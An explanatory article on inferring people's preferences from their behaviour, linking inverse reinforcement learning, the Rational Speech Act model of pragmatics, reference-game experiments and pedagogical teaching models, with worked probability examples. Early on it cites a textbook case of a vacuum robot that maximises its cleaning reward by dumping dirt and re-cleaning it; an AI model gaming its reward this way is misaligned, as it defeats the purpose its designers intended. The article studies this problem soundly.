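# Reading human behaviour as communication: pragmatic inference and the learning of preferences from demonstrations

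## Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what she does. Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how listeners infer what a speaker means from the words she uses. In both, an observer sees someone make a choice and infers the purpose behind it. During the 2010s, cognitive scientists modelled pragmatic reasoning mathematically, and some roboticists began to apply the same reasoning to actions, because a person who knows a robot is watching may act partly to teach it.

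Roboticists want machines to learn people's aims from their behaviour because people are bad at writing their aims down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Learning from behaviour also works at scale. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of, in which Google Maps engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

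### Rewards and demonstrations

A reward function represents what a person wants by assigning a number to outcomes or actions. In an example from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), a person walks across a grid of coloured tiles, one tile at a time, towards a yellow goal. Reaching the goal is worth 10 points and stepping on a white tile is worth 0. Orange, purple and cyan tiles are each either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), independently of one another, so there are eight possible reward functions. The person knows which of the eight is true, but an observer doesn't and can't tell from the colours.

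A demonstration is a sequence of a person's actions from which a learner infers a reward function. Here it is a walk, recorded as where she stood at each step and which way she went. Suppose the direct route to the goal crosses one orange tile, while a detour crosses only white ones. If orange is dangerous, the direct route earns 10 − 2 = 8 points and the detour earns 10. If orange is safe, both earn 10. (Researchers often add a discount factor, which makes a reward worth a little less the later it comes and so favours short routes, but these sums leave it out.) Seeing her cross the orange tile gives a learner some reason to think orange is safe, and seeing her walk round it gives some reason to think orange is dangerous. If there was no cyan near either route, the learner finds out nothing about cyan in either case.

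To say how much reason, the learner needs Bayes' rule. In words: the probability of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence is proportional to the probability it had before, multiplied by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. In symbols, for a reward function R and a demonstration d:

P(R | d) = P(d | R) · P(R) / Σ P(d | R′) · P(R′)

P(R) is the prior, the learner's belief before the demonstration, and P(R | d) is the posterior, its belief afterwards. The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidate reward functions R′ and makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. P(d | R) is the likelihood, the probability that a person whose wants are described by R would take this walk. Bayes' rule doesn't specify this probability, so the learner needs a model of how people choose.

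### Noisily rational choice

The simplest model has the person always take the best option. It breaks at the first slip, because a single careless step onto a dangerous tile would rule out the true reward function for good. Most researchers therefore assume noisily rational choice: she chooses better options more often, but not always. The usual formula is the softmax or Boltzmann rule,

P(a | R) = exp(β · Q(a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(a′))

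where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Q(a) is the value of option a under the reward function R, meaning the total reward she can expect if she picks a now and acts well afterwards. The sum runs over all the options she has.

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she picks the best option. At β = 0, every term equals 1 and she chooses uniformly at random. As β goes to infinity, the probability that she picks the best option goes to 1. With two options whose values differ by one point, she picks the better one 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1, 88% at β = 2 and 99% at β = 5. Some papers, including that of Ho and colleagues, divide the values by a temperature instead of multiplying them by β, so a temperature near zero gives near-perfect choice and a very high one gives nearly random choice.

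One justification for the exponential in the softmax rule comes from information theory. Suppose an observer knows only that a person's average reward falls short of the best possible by some fixed amount. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proves that, of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the softmax rule has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds no further assumption about her. β is larger when the shortfall is smaller. Economists reached the same formula by assuming that the person always chooses what is best for her, but that some of what influences her is hidden from the observer. Rawat and Rust show that if the hidden influences follow a particular bell-like curve (the extreme value distribution), her choices look like softmax from outside. On that reading, the noise comes from the observer's ignorance, not from mistakes by the person.

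The softmax rule is still the default, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) treats it as the standard model of human choice when engineers train language models on people's comparisons between outputs. But the rule is too simple. With any β above zero, the best option is always the most likely choice, so the rule can account for occasional mistakes but not for the cases where people reliably prefer the worse option. *Human irrationality* (2021) has separate models for short-sightedness, loss aversion and the tendency to overestimate one's control over chance events. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that machines need richer models of this kind to infer people's values accurately.

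### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) treats IRL as Bayesian inference. The method starts with a prior over reward functions, uses the softmax rule for the likelihood of each observed action, and computes the posterior.

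A fork in a path is enough to see it work. Under hypothesis A the left path is worth 2 to the person and the right path 1. Under hypothesis B the left is worth 1 and the right 2. The learner starts with even odds and sets β = 1. If A is true, she goes left with probability

e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73

and if B is true, with probability 0.27. She goes left. By Bayes' rule the probability of A is now

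(0.73 × 0.5) / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) = 0.73.

The two answers match only because the hypotheses mirror each other and the prior was even. A learner that started by giving A a 10% chance would move to 23%. If she comes back and goes left again, the learner with the even prior moves to 88%, and a third left turn takes it to 95%, though a right turn would cancel the effect of one left turn.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that a robot with a belief like that does best, on average, by acting on the mean of the reward functions, each weighted by its posterior probability. After one left turn, the left path has a mean value of 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 1 = 1.73 and the right path 1.27, so a robot choosing a path for her should go left.

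The learner's confidence depends as much on the β it assumes as on what the person does. A learner that assumed β = 5 would be 99% sure of A after a single left turn. If the person actually chooses at β = 1, she takes her worse path about a quarter of the time, and each time the learner is 99% sure of something false.

The same calculation on the tile grid shows that avoiding a tile is weak evidence of danger when the detour is as good as crossing a safe tile. The two options are the direct route and the detour, again with β = 1 and even odds. If orange is dangerous, she takes the direct route with probability 0.12. If orange is safe, the routes tie and she takes it with probability 0.5. Seeing her cross the orange tile therefore raises the probability that orange is safe to 0.81. Seeing her walk round it raises the probability that orange is dangerous only to 0.64, because she would have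 gone round half the time even if orange were safe.

More data can't always distinguish between two hypotheses. Under another hypothesis, C, the left path is worth 102 and the right path 101. The softmax rule responds only to differences in value, so C predicts exactly the same behaviour as A at the fork, however long the learner watches. The learner can tell them apart only if the situation changes. For example, if a third path worth 50 opened up, a person of type A would nearly always take it, while a person of type C would ignore it. This ambiguity is a general property of IRL, and Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, take it as settled that no method recovers the exact reward function from behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir gave this ambiguity as their reason for keeping a whole probability distribution instead of one best guess.

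These inferences rest on assumptions about the person. Ramachandran and Amir state two: she is trying to earn reward rather than exploring to see what happens, and her way of choosing stays the same over time. Neither assumption holds for someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer sampling film genres. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what a learner can infer about such a person.

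Another assumption of standard IRL, usually left unstated, is that the person acts as if nobody were learning from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "demonstration by expert": she does the task as well as she can on her own, "as if no robot exists". In their example, making one cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. A person who wanted to teach would also show it where the spare coffee is and what to do about a pot left too long on the hotplate. If she opened the store cupboard to show the robot the spare coffee and took nothing out, a learner built on standard IRL would have to treat the detour as noise or as a preference for opening the cupboard.

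The assumption that a person is only doing the task is harmless for many uses. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, accept it for a self-driving car that learns from watching other drivers, who have no interest in teaching it. They doubt it when the person knows the robot needs to learn, because she may then be showing the task as well as doing it.

### Cooperative speakers

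Listeners make the opposite assumption about speech, that the speaker chose her words for their benefit. Suppose a flatmate says "I ate some of the pizza". The sentence would be true even if she had eaten all of it, but most listeners conclude that some is left.

The philosopher Paul Grice called an inference of this kind an implicature, meaning something a speaker conveys beyond what her words mean. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) explained implicatures by a cooperative principle, under which hearers expect each contribution to a conversation to be what the conversation's purpose requires at that point. Under this principle he listed more specific maxims. Roughly, speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. The pizza example depends on the demand for enough information.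 The hearer wants to know whether any pizza is left, and the speaker knows how much she ate. If she had eaten all of it, a cooperative speaker would have said "all", which is as short as "some" and would have told him more. He therefore infers that she didn't eat it all.

This reasoning predates Grice. *Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes John Stuart Mill's 1867 observation that someone who hears "I saw some of your children today" may infer that the speaker did not see them all. Mill adds that this inference holds only if the speaker must have known whether those were all the children. A speaker can also cancel an implicature, as in "I ate some of the pizza, in fact I ate all of it", which is slightly odd but not contradictory. What the hearer infers beyond the literal meaning depends on an assumption about the speaker, and the inference is lost when that assumption fails, as it fairly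 often does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature includes among the standing objections to Grice's theory that speakers often have goals other than cooperation. For example, a flatmate who ate all the pizza may say "some" because he feels guilty.

*Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) formalizes this reasoning as the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model. The speaker chooses words according to a softmax rule, and the listener applies Bayes' rule to that model of the speaker to infer what the speaker meant. The mathematics is the same as in IRL, except that the speaker's goal is to inform the listener.

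Grice wanted to treat talking as one variety of purposive, rational behaviour, and he matched his maxims with examples from joint work. If you are repairing a car and need four screws, your helper should pass you four, and a helper in the kitchen should not pass salt when you need sugar. Passing the screws is cooperative, but it need not communicate anything. Other actions are meant only to inform. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), an oncoming driver flashes her headlights at night. She wants you to believe that your lights are off, and she wants part of your reason to be that you recognise she is trying to tell you so. Grice contrasted such cases with Herod presenting Salome with the head of John the Baptist. Herod wanted her to believe that John was dead, but she could conclude that from the head alone, without considering what he intended.

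Demonstrations fall somewhere between ordinary action and deliberate communication. A person who crosses an orange tile gives evidence that orange is safe, whether or not she means to teach anyone. If she went out of her way to cross it because a robot was watching, the robot can infer more, both from the tile she crossed and from the ones she didn't. But if she only wanted to reach the goal, a robot that assumes she was teaching it will infer things she never meant and that may be false. When is a person's action like an utterance, and should a learner interpret it as one?

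## The informative speaker and the pragmatic listener

Psychologists study pragmatic reasoning with a reference game. A speaker and a listener see the same few objects. The speaker has one in mind and can say only one word to identify it, and the listener guesses which object she means. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and she can say "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". If she says "blue", the word is true of two objects, but the listener has a reason to choose the blue square, because she could have identified the circle unambiguously by saying "circle".

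The RSA model quantifies this reason. It describes a literal listener, an informative speaker who tries to get that listener to pick the right object, and a pragmatic listener who reasons about the speaker.

### The three agents

The literal listener uses only what the words mean and how likely each object was to come up. Write w for the word, r for the object (the referent), and T(w, r) for a number that is 1 if the word is true of the object and 0 if it is false. On hearing w, the literal listener believes

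L₀(r | w) = T(w, r) · P(r) / Σ T(w, r′) · P(r′)

The literal listener rules out every object the word is false of and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. In *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, a review of this research, Degen (2023) treats him as a modelling device. Such listeners need not exist, but the model needs one so that the speaker has someone to choose her words for.

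The informative speaker wants the literal listener to settle on the object she has in mind, and she would rather not spend much effort on it. The utility of a word to her is

U(w, r) = ln L₀(r | w) − cost(w)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the word would make the literal listener certain of the right object, the logarithm is 0. If it would leave him at 1/2, the logarithm is −0.69, and at 1/4 it is −1.39. A false word would put him at zero, where the logarithm is minus infinity, so she never uses one. The cost can stand for the length of the word, the difficulty of thinking of it, or anything else that makes it a nuisance to produce. She then chooses by the softmax rule:

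S(w | r) = exp(β · U(w, r)) / Σ exp(β · U(w′, r))

The sum runs over all the words she could have used, and β is the same rationality parameter as in IRL, though linguists usually write it α. When β = 1 and all words have the same cost, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so she uses each word in proportion to the chance that the literal listener would pick the right object on hearing it.

These formulas reflect some of Grice's maxims. As Degen points out, the ban on false words corresponds to the maxim of truthfulness, the logarithm to the demand for enough information, and the cost term to brevity, which is one part of the demand for clarity.

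The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule with this speaker as the likelihood:

L₁(r | w) = S(w | r) · P(r) / Σ S(w | r′) · P(r′)

This is the Bayesian calculation from IRL, applied to someone who chooses in order to inform. The w in the formulas can be a word, but it can also be an example a teacher picks or a route a demonstrator walks.

In principle, another speaker could choose her words for the pragmatic listener, another listener could reason about that speaker, and so on. Most RSA models stop at the pragmatic listener, which is enough to capture the reasoning Grice described.

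### Working through the game

Suppose the three objects are equally likely, words take no effort to say, and β = 1. On hearing "blue", the literal listener assigns probability 1/2 each to the blue square and the blue circle. On hearing "square", he assigns 1/2 to each of the two squares. "Circle" and "green" each fit only one object, so either word makes him certain.

If the speaker means the blue square, her two true words would each leave him at 1/2, and she uses each half the time. If she means the blue circle, "blue" would leave him at 1/2 and "circle" at 1, so she says "blue" with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3. Her choices for all three objects are:

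| Object she means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares the entries in the "blue" column:

L₁(blue square | "blue") = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5

So he leans towards the square, but only slightly. He leans further if the speaker is more reliable. At β = 4, a speaker who means the blue circle says "blue" with probability (1/2)⁴ / ((1/2)⁴ + 1) = 1/17, while one who means the blue square still says it half the time, because her two words remain equally informative. The listener now gives the square a probability of 17/19, or about 0.89. At β = 0, the speaker picks a true word at random, and the listener gives the square a probability of 1/2, as the literal listener does.

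The prior can outweigh this inference about the speaker. Suppose the blue circle stands out, perhaps because it is the only round object, and people expect speakers to refer to it half the time and to each square a quarter of the time. A literal listener with this prior would give the circle a probability of 2/3 on hearing "blue". For the pragmatic listener at β = 1, the blue square gets 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 and the circle gets 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 before rescaling, so the circle's probability is 4/7. (The literal listener that the speaker imagines keeps an even prior here. Degen notes that models differ on this.) Reasoning about the speaker lowers the circle's probability from 2/3 to 4/7, but the listener still chooses the circle.

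The same formulas handle the inference from "some" to "not all". In Degen's example, Alex may have eaten anything from none to all of four cookies, each number equally likely, and the speaker can say "none", "some" or "all". "Some" is literally true of one, two, three or four cookies, so a literal listener who hears it assigns a probability of 1/4 to Alex having eaten all four. A speaker who knows that Alex ate all four says "all" with probability 0.8 and "some" with probability 0.2. If Alex ate one, two or three, "some" is the only true word she can say. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore assigns a probability of 0.2 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2), or 1/16, to Alex having eaten all four. The implicature is a matter of degree here, whereas on the traditional account it either arises or doesn't. It also depends on what the listener believed beforehand. If he had been 80% sure that Alex ate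 all four, and had given each other number a 5% chance, he would still be 52% sure of it after hearing "some".

### What else she could have said

All of these inferences depend on the words the speaker could have used but didn't. If she can't say "circle" and the rest of the game stays the same, she has to say "blue" when she means the blue circle, but she can say "blue" or "square" when she means the blue square. A listener who hears "blue" then gives the circle a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3, whereas "blue" favoured the square when "circle" was available.

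This version of the inference doesn't need a helpful speaker. The result is 2/3 at every β, including zero, because it depends only on how many true words the speaker had for each object. In the original game, the blue square and the blue circle each have two true words, so counting them favours neither object. The listener can favour the square only if he thinks she was trying to be understood.

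Giving a word a cost is like partly removing it from the speaker's options. If "circle" were awkward to say, with a cost of ln 2 (about 0.69), it would lose its advantage over "blue" at β = 1. A speaker who meant the blue circle would then use the two words equally often, and the listener would learn nothing beyond the literal meaning.

Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, give the example of a bakery that sells a plain apple pie, an apple pie with a cinnamon crumb topping, and a Black Forest cake. A customer who asks for "apple pie" gets the plain one, because someone who wanted the topping would have mentioned it. If the only apple pie that day has the topping, the same order refers to that one.

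A listener who is wrong about the alternatives can therefore be confidently wrong about the meaning. Suppose he assumes β = 4 and believes that "circle" was available when it wasn't. He gives the blue square a probability of 0.89, when the correct value is 1/3. A literal listener would give it 1/2. A robot that is mistaken about what a person could have done can make the same error when it learns a reward function.

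### A nearly perfect correlation

The experiment that made the RSA model famous used this game. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, recruited 745 people online and gave each of them a single trial. Each trial showed three objects that varied on two of three dimensions (colour, shape and texture). The researchers varied how many objects shared each of the target object's features, which produced seven types of display.

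There were three groups of participants, and each participant bet by dividing a stake of 100 between the options. The 206 people in the speaker group bet on which word someone would use for a given object. The 263 people in the listener group read a word such as "blue" and bet on which object the speaker meant. The 276 people in the salience group had the same task as the listeners, except that the speaker had used a word they didn't know. Their bets showed which objects people expect a speaker to mention when the word doesn't help, and the researchers used these bets as the prior P(r).

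If the speaker assumes an even prior, costs are equal and β = 1, the speaker formula makes the probability of using each true word proportional to 1 divided by the number of objects it fits. "Blue" fits two objects and "circle" fits one, so a speaker who means the blue circle should prefer "circle" two to one. This rule correlated at 0.98 with the speakers' bets. The listeners' bets correlated at only 0.19 with the salience bets alone, but when Frank and Goodman multiplied the salience bets by the speaker rule, as Bayes' rule requires, the correlation rose to 0.99.

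Some of that correlation comes from easy cases. If the only blue object is a circle, anyone who hears "blue" will bet everything on the circle, and any model that includes the meaning of "blue" will predict this. Frank and Goodman therefore removed every case where the model predicted 0 or 100. The correlation fell to 0.87, which is still high. They concluded that the model captured some of the richness of human pragmatic inference.

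### A literal listener fits as well

Frank and Goodman didn't compare their model with a listener who ignores the speaker's reasons. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) did, in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, and their results undermine most of the support that the listener data had seemed to give the model.

They first sorted the original items. In about a third, the word fitted only one object. In about 40%, reasoning about the speaker could not help, for example because all three objects were identical. A pragmatic and a literal listener should behave differently only on the remaining quarter or so. Most of these, about 17% of the total, resembled the blue square game, where the pragmatic listener prefers one object. In the other 8% or so, he can only rule an object out. A high correlation on the other three-quarters of the items therefore can't show whether anyone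 reasoned pragmatically.

Sikos and colleagues then ran three experiments of their own, again with one trial per person. They compared the RSA model at β = 1 with a literal listener that has the same measured prior. The largest experiment kept 3,374 participants and used 24 conditions, with coloured pictures of boots, mitts, fish and tables. When one word was more informative, speakers chose it 97% of the time if it named a shape and 89% if it named a colour, as the model expects. But the literal listener predicted the listeners' choices slightly better than the RSA model, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.87. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.52.

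In the conditions that matched the blue square game, a typical display had a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. If the speaker says "blue" or "boot", a pragmatic listener should prefer the blue boot, because each of the other two objects has a word of its own. Guessing between the two objects that fit the word would give 50%. The share of listeners who chose the blue boot, or its counterpart in other displays, was:

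| Experiment by Sikos and colleagues | After a colour word | After a shape word |
|---|---|---|
| 1: one trial, 24 conditions | 49% | 46% |
| 2: only displays of this type (boots and mitts) | 64% | 45% |
| 3: a story in which the listener must help defuse a bomb | 61% | 37% |

The bomb story was meant to make people try harder. They rated the task as more engaging, at 87.6 out of 100 against 81.4, but they reasoned no more pragmatically. Over the three experiments, Sikos and colleagues found pragmatic choices in two of the 24 conditions, both with colour words, and the RSA model never outperformed the literal listener on a whole data set. They suggest that people expect a noun when someone names an object, so an adjective such as "blue" makes them stop and wonder why the speaker chose it. The basic RSA model does not account for this effect.

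At β = 1 the pragmatic listener should choose the blue boot only 60% of the time, but the speakers in the experiment were much more reliable than β = 1 implies. When they meant the blue mitt, they said "blue" only 6% of the time, almost exactly the 1/17 that the formula gives at β = 4. When they meant the blue boot, they said "blue" 32% of the time. A listener who knew this and started with even odds should have given the blue boot a probability of 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.06), or 84%, after "blue". The same calculation gives 87% after "boot". The real listeners chose the blue boot only 49% and 46% of the time, so they ignored most of the information in the speakers' choice of word.

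Where the RSA model fit the listeners' choices well, it did so because of the prior. In one example, the display has two identical blue boots and one blue mitt, and the word is "blue". A speaker who meant the mitt would probably have said "mitt", so with an even prior the model gives the mitt only 24%. But the mitt is the odd one out, and 69% of people in the salience group chose it. With that figure as the prior, the RSA model gives the mitt 58% and the literal listener gives it 69%, while 79% of listeners chose it. The RSA model favours the mitt only because the prior outweighs the inference about the speaker, and that inference moves the prediction further from the listeners' choices.

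Sikos and colleagues caution that the salience group, their baseline, also knew that a speaker was trying to refer to something, so the group's choices may already reflect some thought about what speakers tend to mention. The literal listener in this comparison has some knowledge of speakers and ignores only why the speaker chose one word over another.

*Comparing Models of Associative Meaning* (2018) reports a similar result for another word game, a simplified version of Codenames in which one player gives a one-word clue to help another pick out words on the table. The study found no strong evidence of the reasoning that RSA-like models predict. The best predictor of people's choices, especially the listeners', was how often the clue and the word on the table occur next to each other in ordinary text.

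For a robot that learns from people, the results about speakers matter more than those about listeners. The robot is the listener, and its engineers can program it to draw whatever inferences the evidence supports, but they need to know whether people choose their words or actions to inform. In this game, people plainly do. The results about listeners are a reason for caution in the reverse case, where a machine chooses a subtle signal and relies on a person to work out why.

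### Listeners differ, and some of them learn

An obvious objection to Sikos and colleagues is that a single trial on a website is a poor substitute for conversation. They agree that richer settings may bring out more pragmatic reasoning, but point out that the setting can't be the whole explanation, because speakers did well in it. They also suggest that the RSA model could be kept as a description of what an ideal listener should compute, while real listeners use an approximation that takes less computation. One game is also not enough to reject the whole framework, since Degen lists successful applications to vagueness, figurative language, politeness and other social meaning, and the formation of conventions.

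Listeners have a better chance to reason pragmatically in longer games. Many of these games restrict the speaker to a few permitted messages, so some features have no word. This creates two kinds of trial. In what researchers call a simple trial, one of the two matching objects has no other message available, as happened when the speaker lost the word "circle", and the listener can find the answer just by counting the available messages. In a complex trial, as in the original blue square game, the listener has to assume that the speaker is trying to be informative.

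Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, gave 51 people many trials of both kinds and found that a model with a mixed population of listeners predicted their choices better than a model in which everyone reasons alike. They estimated that about 30% were literal listeners, 56% could solve only the simple trials, and 14% reasoned like the pragmatic listener.

Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, repeated the experiment with 254 listeners. On average, people chose the right object on 72% of simple trials and 62% of complex ones, where guessing gives about 50%. The same three groups appeared in different proportions, roughly 34% literal, 26% in between and 40% pragmatic. Some of the change may be due to the pictures, since Mayn and Demberg used plain coloured shapes instead of the earlier experiment's monsters and robots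 with accessories. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning* had shown that people sometimes chose the right picture in the earlier experiment just because it looked like the message.

They also asked people to explain their choices. Of the participants in the pragmatic group whose explanations fitted one of the expected patterns, 79% correctly reasoned, for both kinds of trial, that the speaker could have used a clearer message for the other object and didn't. Most of the literal group said they had guessed. Fifteen people took "red" to mean the one object that wasn't red, an interpretation that no RSA model allows for, and Mayn and Demberg left them out of the main analysis.

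People who scored higher on tests of logical reasoning chose the right object more often, and so did people who were better at working out what characters in a story were thinking and feeling. Mayn and Demberg found no evidence that working memory made a difference. The link with understanding characters fits the idea that players think about the speaker's mind, but the link with logical reasoning suggests that the game is also partly a test of logic.

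Duff and colleagues take up that possibility in a direct answer to Sikos and colleagues. They propose that people can reason pragmatically but don't start out that way, because it takes effort. In their model, a listener tries the literal reading first. If that leaves more than one candidate, he may try a more demanding strategy, or he may give up and guess. Each time a strategy fails, he becomes less inclined to use it. People differ in how strongly failure counts against a strategy and in how long they keep looking before guessing.

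They tested this on 149 people, who played 36 rounds and found out after each one whether they were right. To measure persistence, they gave the same people anagrams, some of which had no solution, and timed how long they kept trying. People who spent longer on the impossible anagrams also did better in the reference game. The evidence on sensitivity to failure was inconclusive. Accuracy rose from 63% in the first quarter of the game to 74% in the last on simple trials, and from 56% to 59% on complex ones. Correct answers took a median of 1.7 seconds when the message was unambiguous, 3.1 seconds on simple trials and 3.7 seconds on complex ones. The model predicted individual results better than a mixture of RSA listeners did, although it overestimated how well people would do on simple trials.

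This preserves the claim that people can do Gricean reasoning but abandons the claim that they do it by default. Performance on the trials that require such reasoning hardly improved, even with feedback after every round. Degen's review, written before this experiment, lists the limits of human thought among the main challenges for the RSA framework. The others are making the models work with realistic numbers of words and meanings, and accounting for how people interpret a sentence piece by piece as they hear it.

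People also differ in how they interpret ordinary sentences. If someone tells you that Mary went to a restaurant and adds "She ate there!", the addition is pointless unless Mary often goes to restaurants without eating. *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (Liu and Demberg, 2026) analysed 1,056 responses from 193 people to sentences of this kind. Half of the responses showed the inference that the event was unusual for that person, 43% showed no inference, and in the rest people noticed the inference and rejected it. The share of responses showing the inference ranged from 15% to 71% across stories. An earlier RSA model of these sentences can derive the inference but treats all listeners as fully rational, so it can't explain why half of the responses lack it. Liu and Demberg extended Duff and colleagues' account to these sentences, which improved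 the prediction of who would draw the inference.

### Listeners who adjust to the speaker

The inference depends on the speaker having chosen her words for a reason, so a listener should drop it when he doubts that she did. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, tested this in a reference game by telling some people that the messages came from another adult and others that they came from a four-year-old. People were much more likely to read an ambiguous message as an implicature, rather than literally, if they thought an adult had sent it than if they thought a child had.

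*A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes similar evidence from eye movements. In a 2011 experiment by Grodner and Sedivy, people followed instructions such as "pick up the tall cup". Listeners normally take "tall" to contrast with a short cup, so they look at the tall cup sooner when a short one is also in view. They did this when the speaker had received no special introduction, but not when the researchers introduced the speaker as having an impairment that affects language and social skills, and the speaker also misnamed objects and gave needlessly long descriptions. Either the introduction or the mistakes would be a good reason to stop assuming a contrast, but the experiment can't show which one made listeners stop because the two came together.

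The RSA model can accommodate this if the listener is unsure what kind of speaker he faces. In the blue square game, suppose he thinks the speaker is equally likely to be informative, with β = 4, or to pick any true word at random. If she means the blue circle, the probability that she says "blue" is the average of 1/17 and 1/2, which is 0.28. If she means the blue square, it is 1/2 for both kinds of speaker. So on hearing "blue" he gives the square a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.28) = 0.64, instead of the 0.89 he would give if he were sure that she was informative. If he thought there was a 90% chance that she was choosing at random, he would give it 0.52.

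People sometimes rely on a speaker's intentions more than the mathematics requires. In an earlier experiment that Mayn and Demberg describe, a simple computer program sent the messages, and the researchers told participants that it picked any true message. On simple trials, the number of available messages still favours one of the objects two to one, whatever the sender's intentions. The participants ignored this and split their choices evenly. They seem to find it much more natural to ask what a speaker was trying to tell them than to count the messages she could have sent.

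*Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) applies the RSA model with the machine as the speaker, where an AI system alerts a person during a time-critical task. A short alert saves time if the person can fill in the rest. The paper notes that the evidence for the model comes from exchanges between people. Researchers had tested speaker models that plan several messages ahead only on simulated listeners, which always fill in the missing part correctly. A real person may instead suspect that the system has overlooked something, and would then get less out of a short alert than the system predicts.

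## The helpful teacher and what silence implies

A teacher who explains a concept through examples faces much the same problem as the speaker in the reference game. Many examples fit the concept, and she has to pick the ones that will lead the learner to it. Suppose she wants to teach "even numbers" with three numbers between 1 and 1,000. If she drew them at random from the 500 even numbers, putting each one back, she would be as likely to draw 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202, since each sequence has probability (1/500)³. But 2, 18, 202 would teach the concept better.

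Suppose a learner thinks the numbers he sees are drawn at random from a concept, and he considers three concepts equally likely: even numbers up to 1,000, all numbers up to 1,000, and the number 2 alone. If he sees 2, 18, 202, he can rule out the number 2 alone. Each draw was twice as likely under "even numbers" as under "all numbers", so the odds are 2³ to 1 and he gives "even numbers" a probability of 8/9. If he sees 2, 2, 2, he is nearly certain that the concept is the number 2 alone, and he gives "even numbers" less than one chance in 100 million.

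### The teacher's equation and the learner's

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, contrast teaching with two kinds of random sampling. In weak sampling, someone picks any object at random and says whether it belongs to the concept, for example by pointing at a desk and saying "not a cat". This rules out some concepts but doesn't favour any of the rest. In strong sampling, someone picks at random from the concept's members, as the learner above assumed. This favours smaller concepts, because each of their members is more likely to be picked.

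A teacher picks her examples with the learner's conclusions in mind. Write h for a hypothesis about the concept and d for the data she shows, which can be numbers, points on a board or a whole sequence of actions. Her choices and the learner's beliefs are then

P_T(d | h) ∝ P_L(h | d)^β

P_L(h | d) ∝ P_T(d | h) · P(h)

where ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to 1. According to the first equation, the teacher chooses data in proportion to how strongly the learner will believe the truth after seeing them, raised to the power β (Shafto and colleagues write α). This is the informative speaker's formula with all costs set to zero. Shafto and colleagues point out that a very high β, with which she would always choose the single best lesson, is risky when she may be wrong about what the learner assumes. The second equation is Bayes' rule with the teacher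 as the likelihood.

The informative speaker in the RSA model chooses her words for a literal listener. This teacher chooses examples for a learner who knows that she is teaching, and he interprets them on the assumption that she is aware he knows this. The teacher's equation and the learner's equation therefore each depend on the solution to the other.

### Finding a fixed point

One way to solve the pair is to start with a guess, compute the teacher from the learner and the learner from the teacher, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. The result is called a fixed point.

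Suppose a toy squeaks and may also light up, and both possibilities are equally likely. If it only squeaks, the teacher can only show the squeak. If it does both, she can show the squeak alone or both functions. A literal learner who sees only the squeak gives each possibility 1/2, while one who sees both functions is certain. At β = 1, a teacher whose toy does both will therefore show only the squeak with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3. A learner who expects this and sees only the squeak gives "it only squeaks" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4. Further rounds strengthen the inference:

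| Round | Learner's belief, after seeing only the squeak, that there is nothing else | Chance that a teacher whose toy does both shows only the squeak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 5/6 | 1/7 |
| 50 | 99/100 | 1/101 |

At the fixed point, the teacher always shows everything and the learner is certain that what he hasn't seen doesn't exist.

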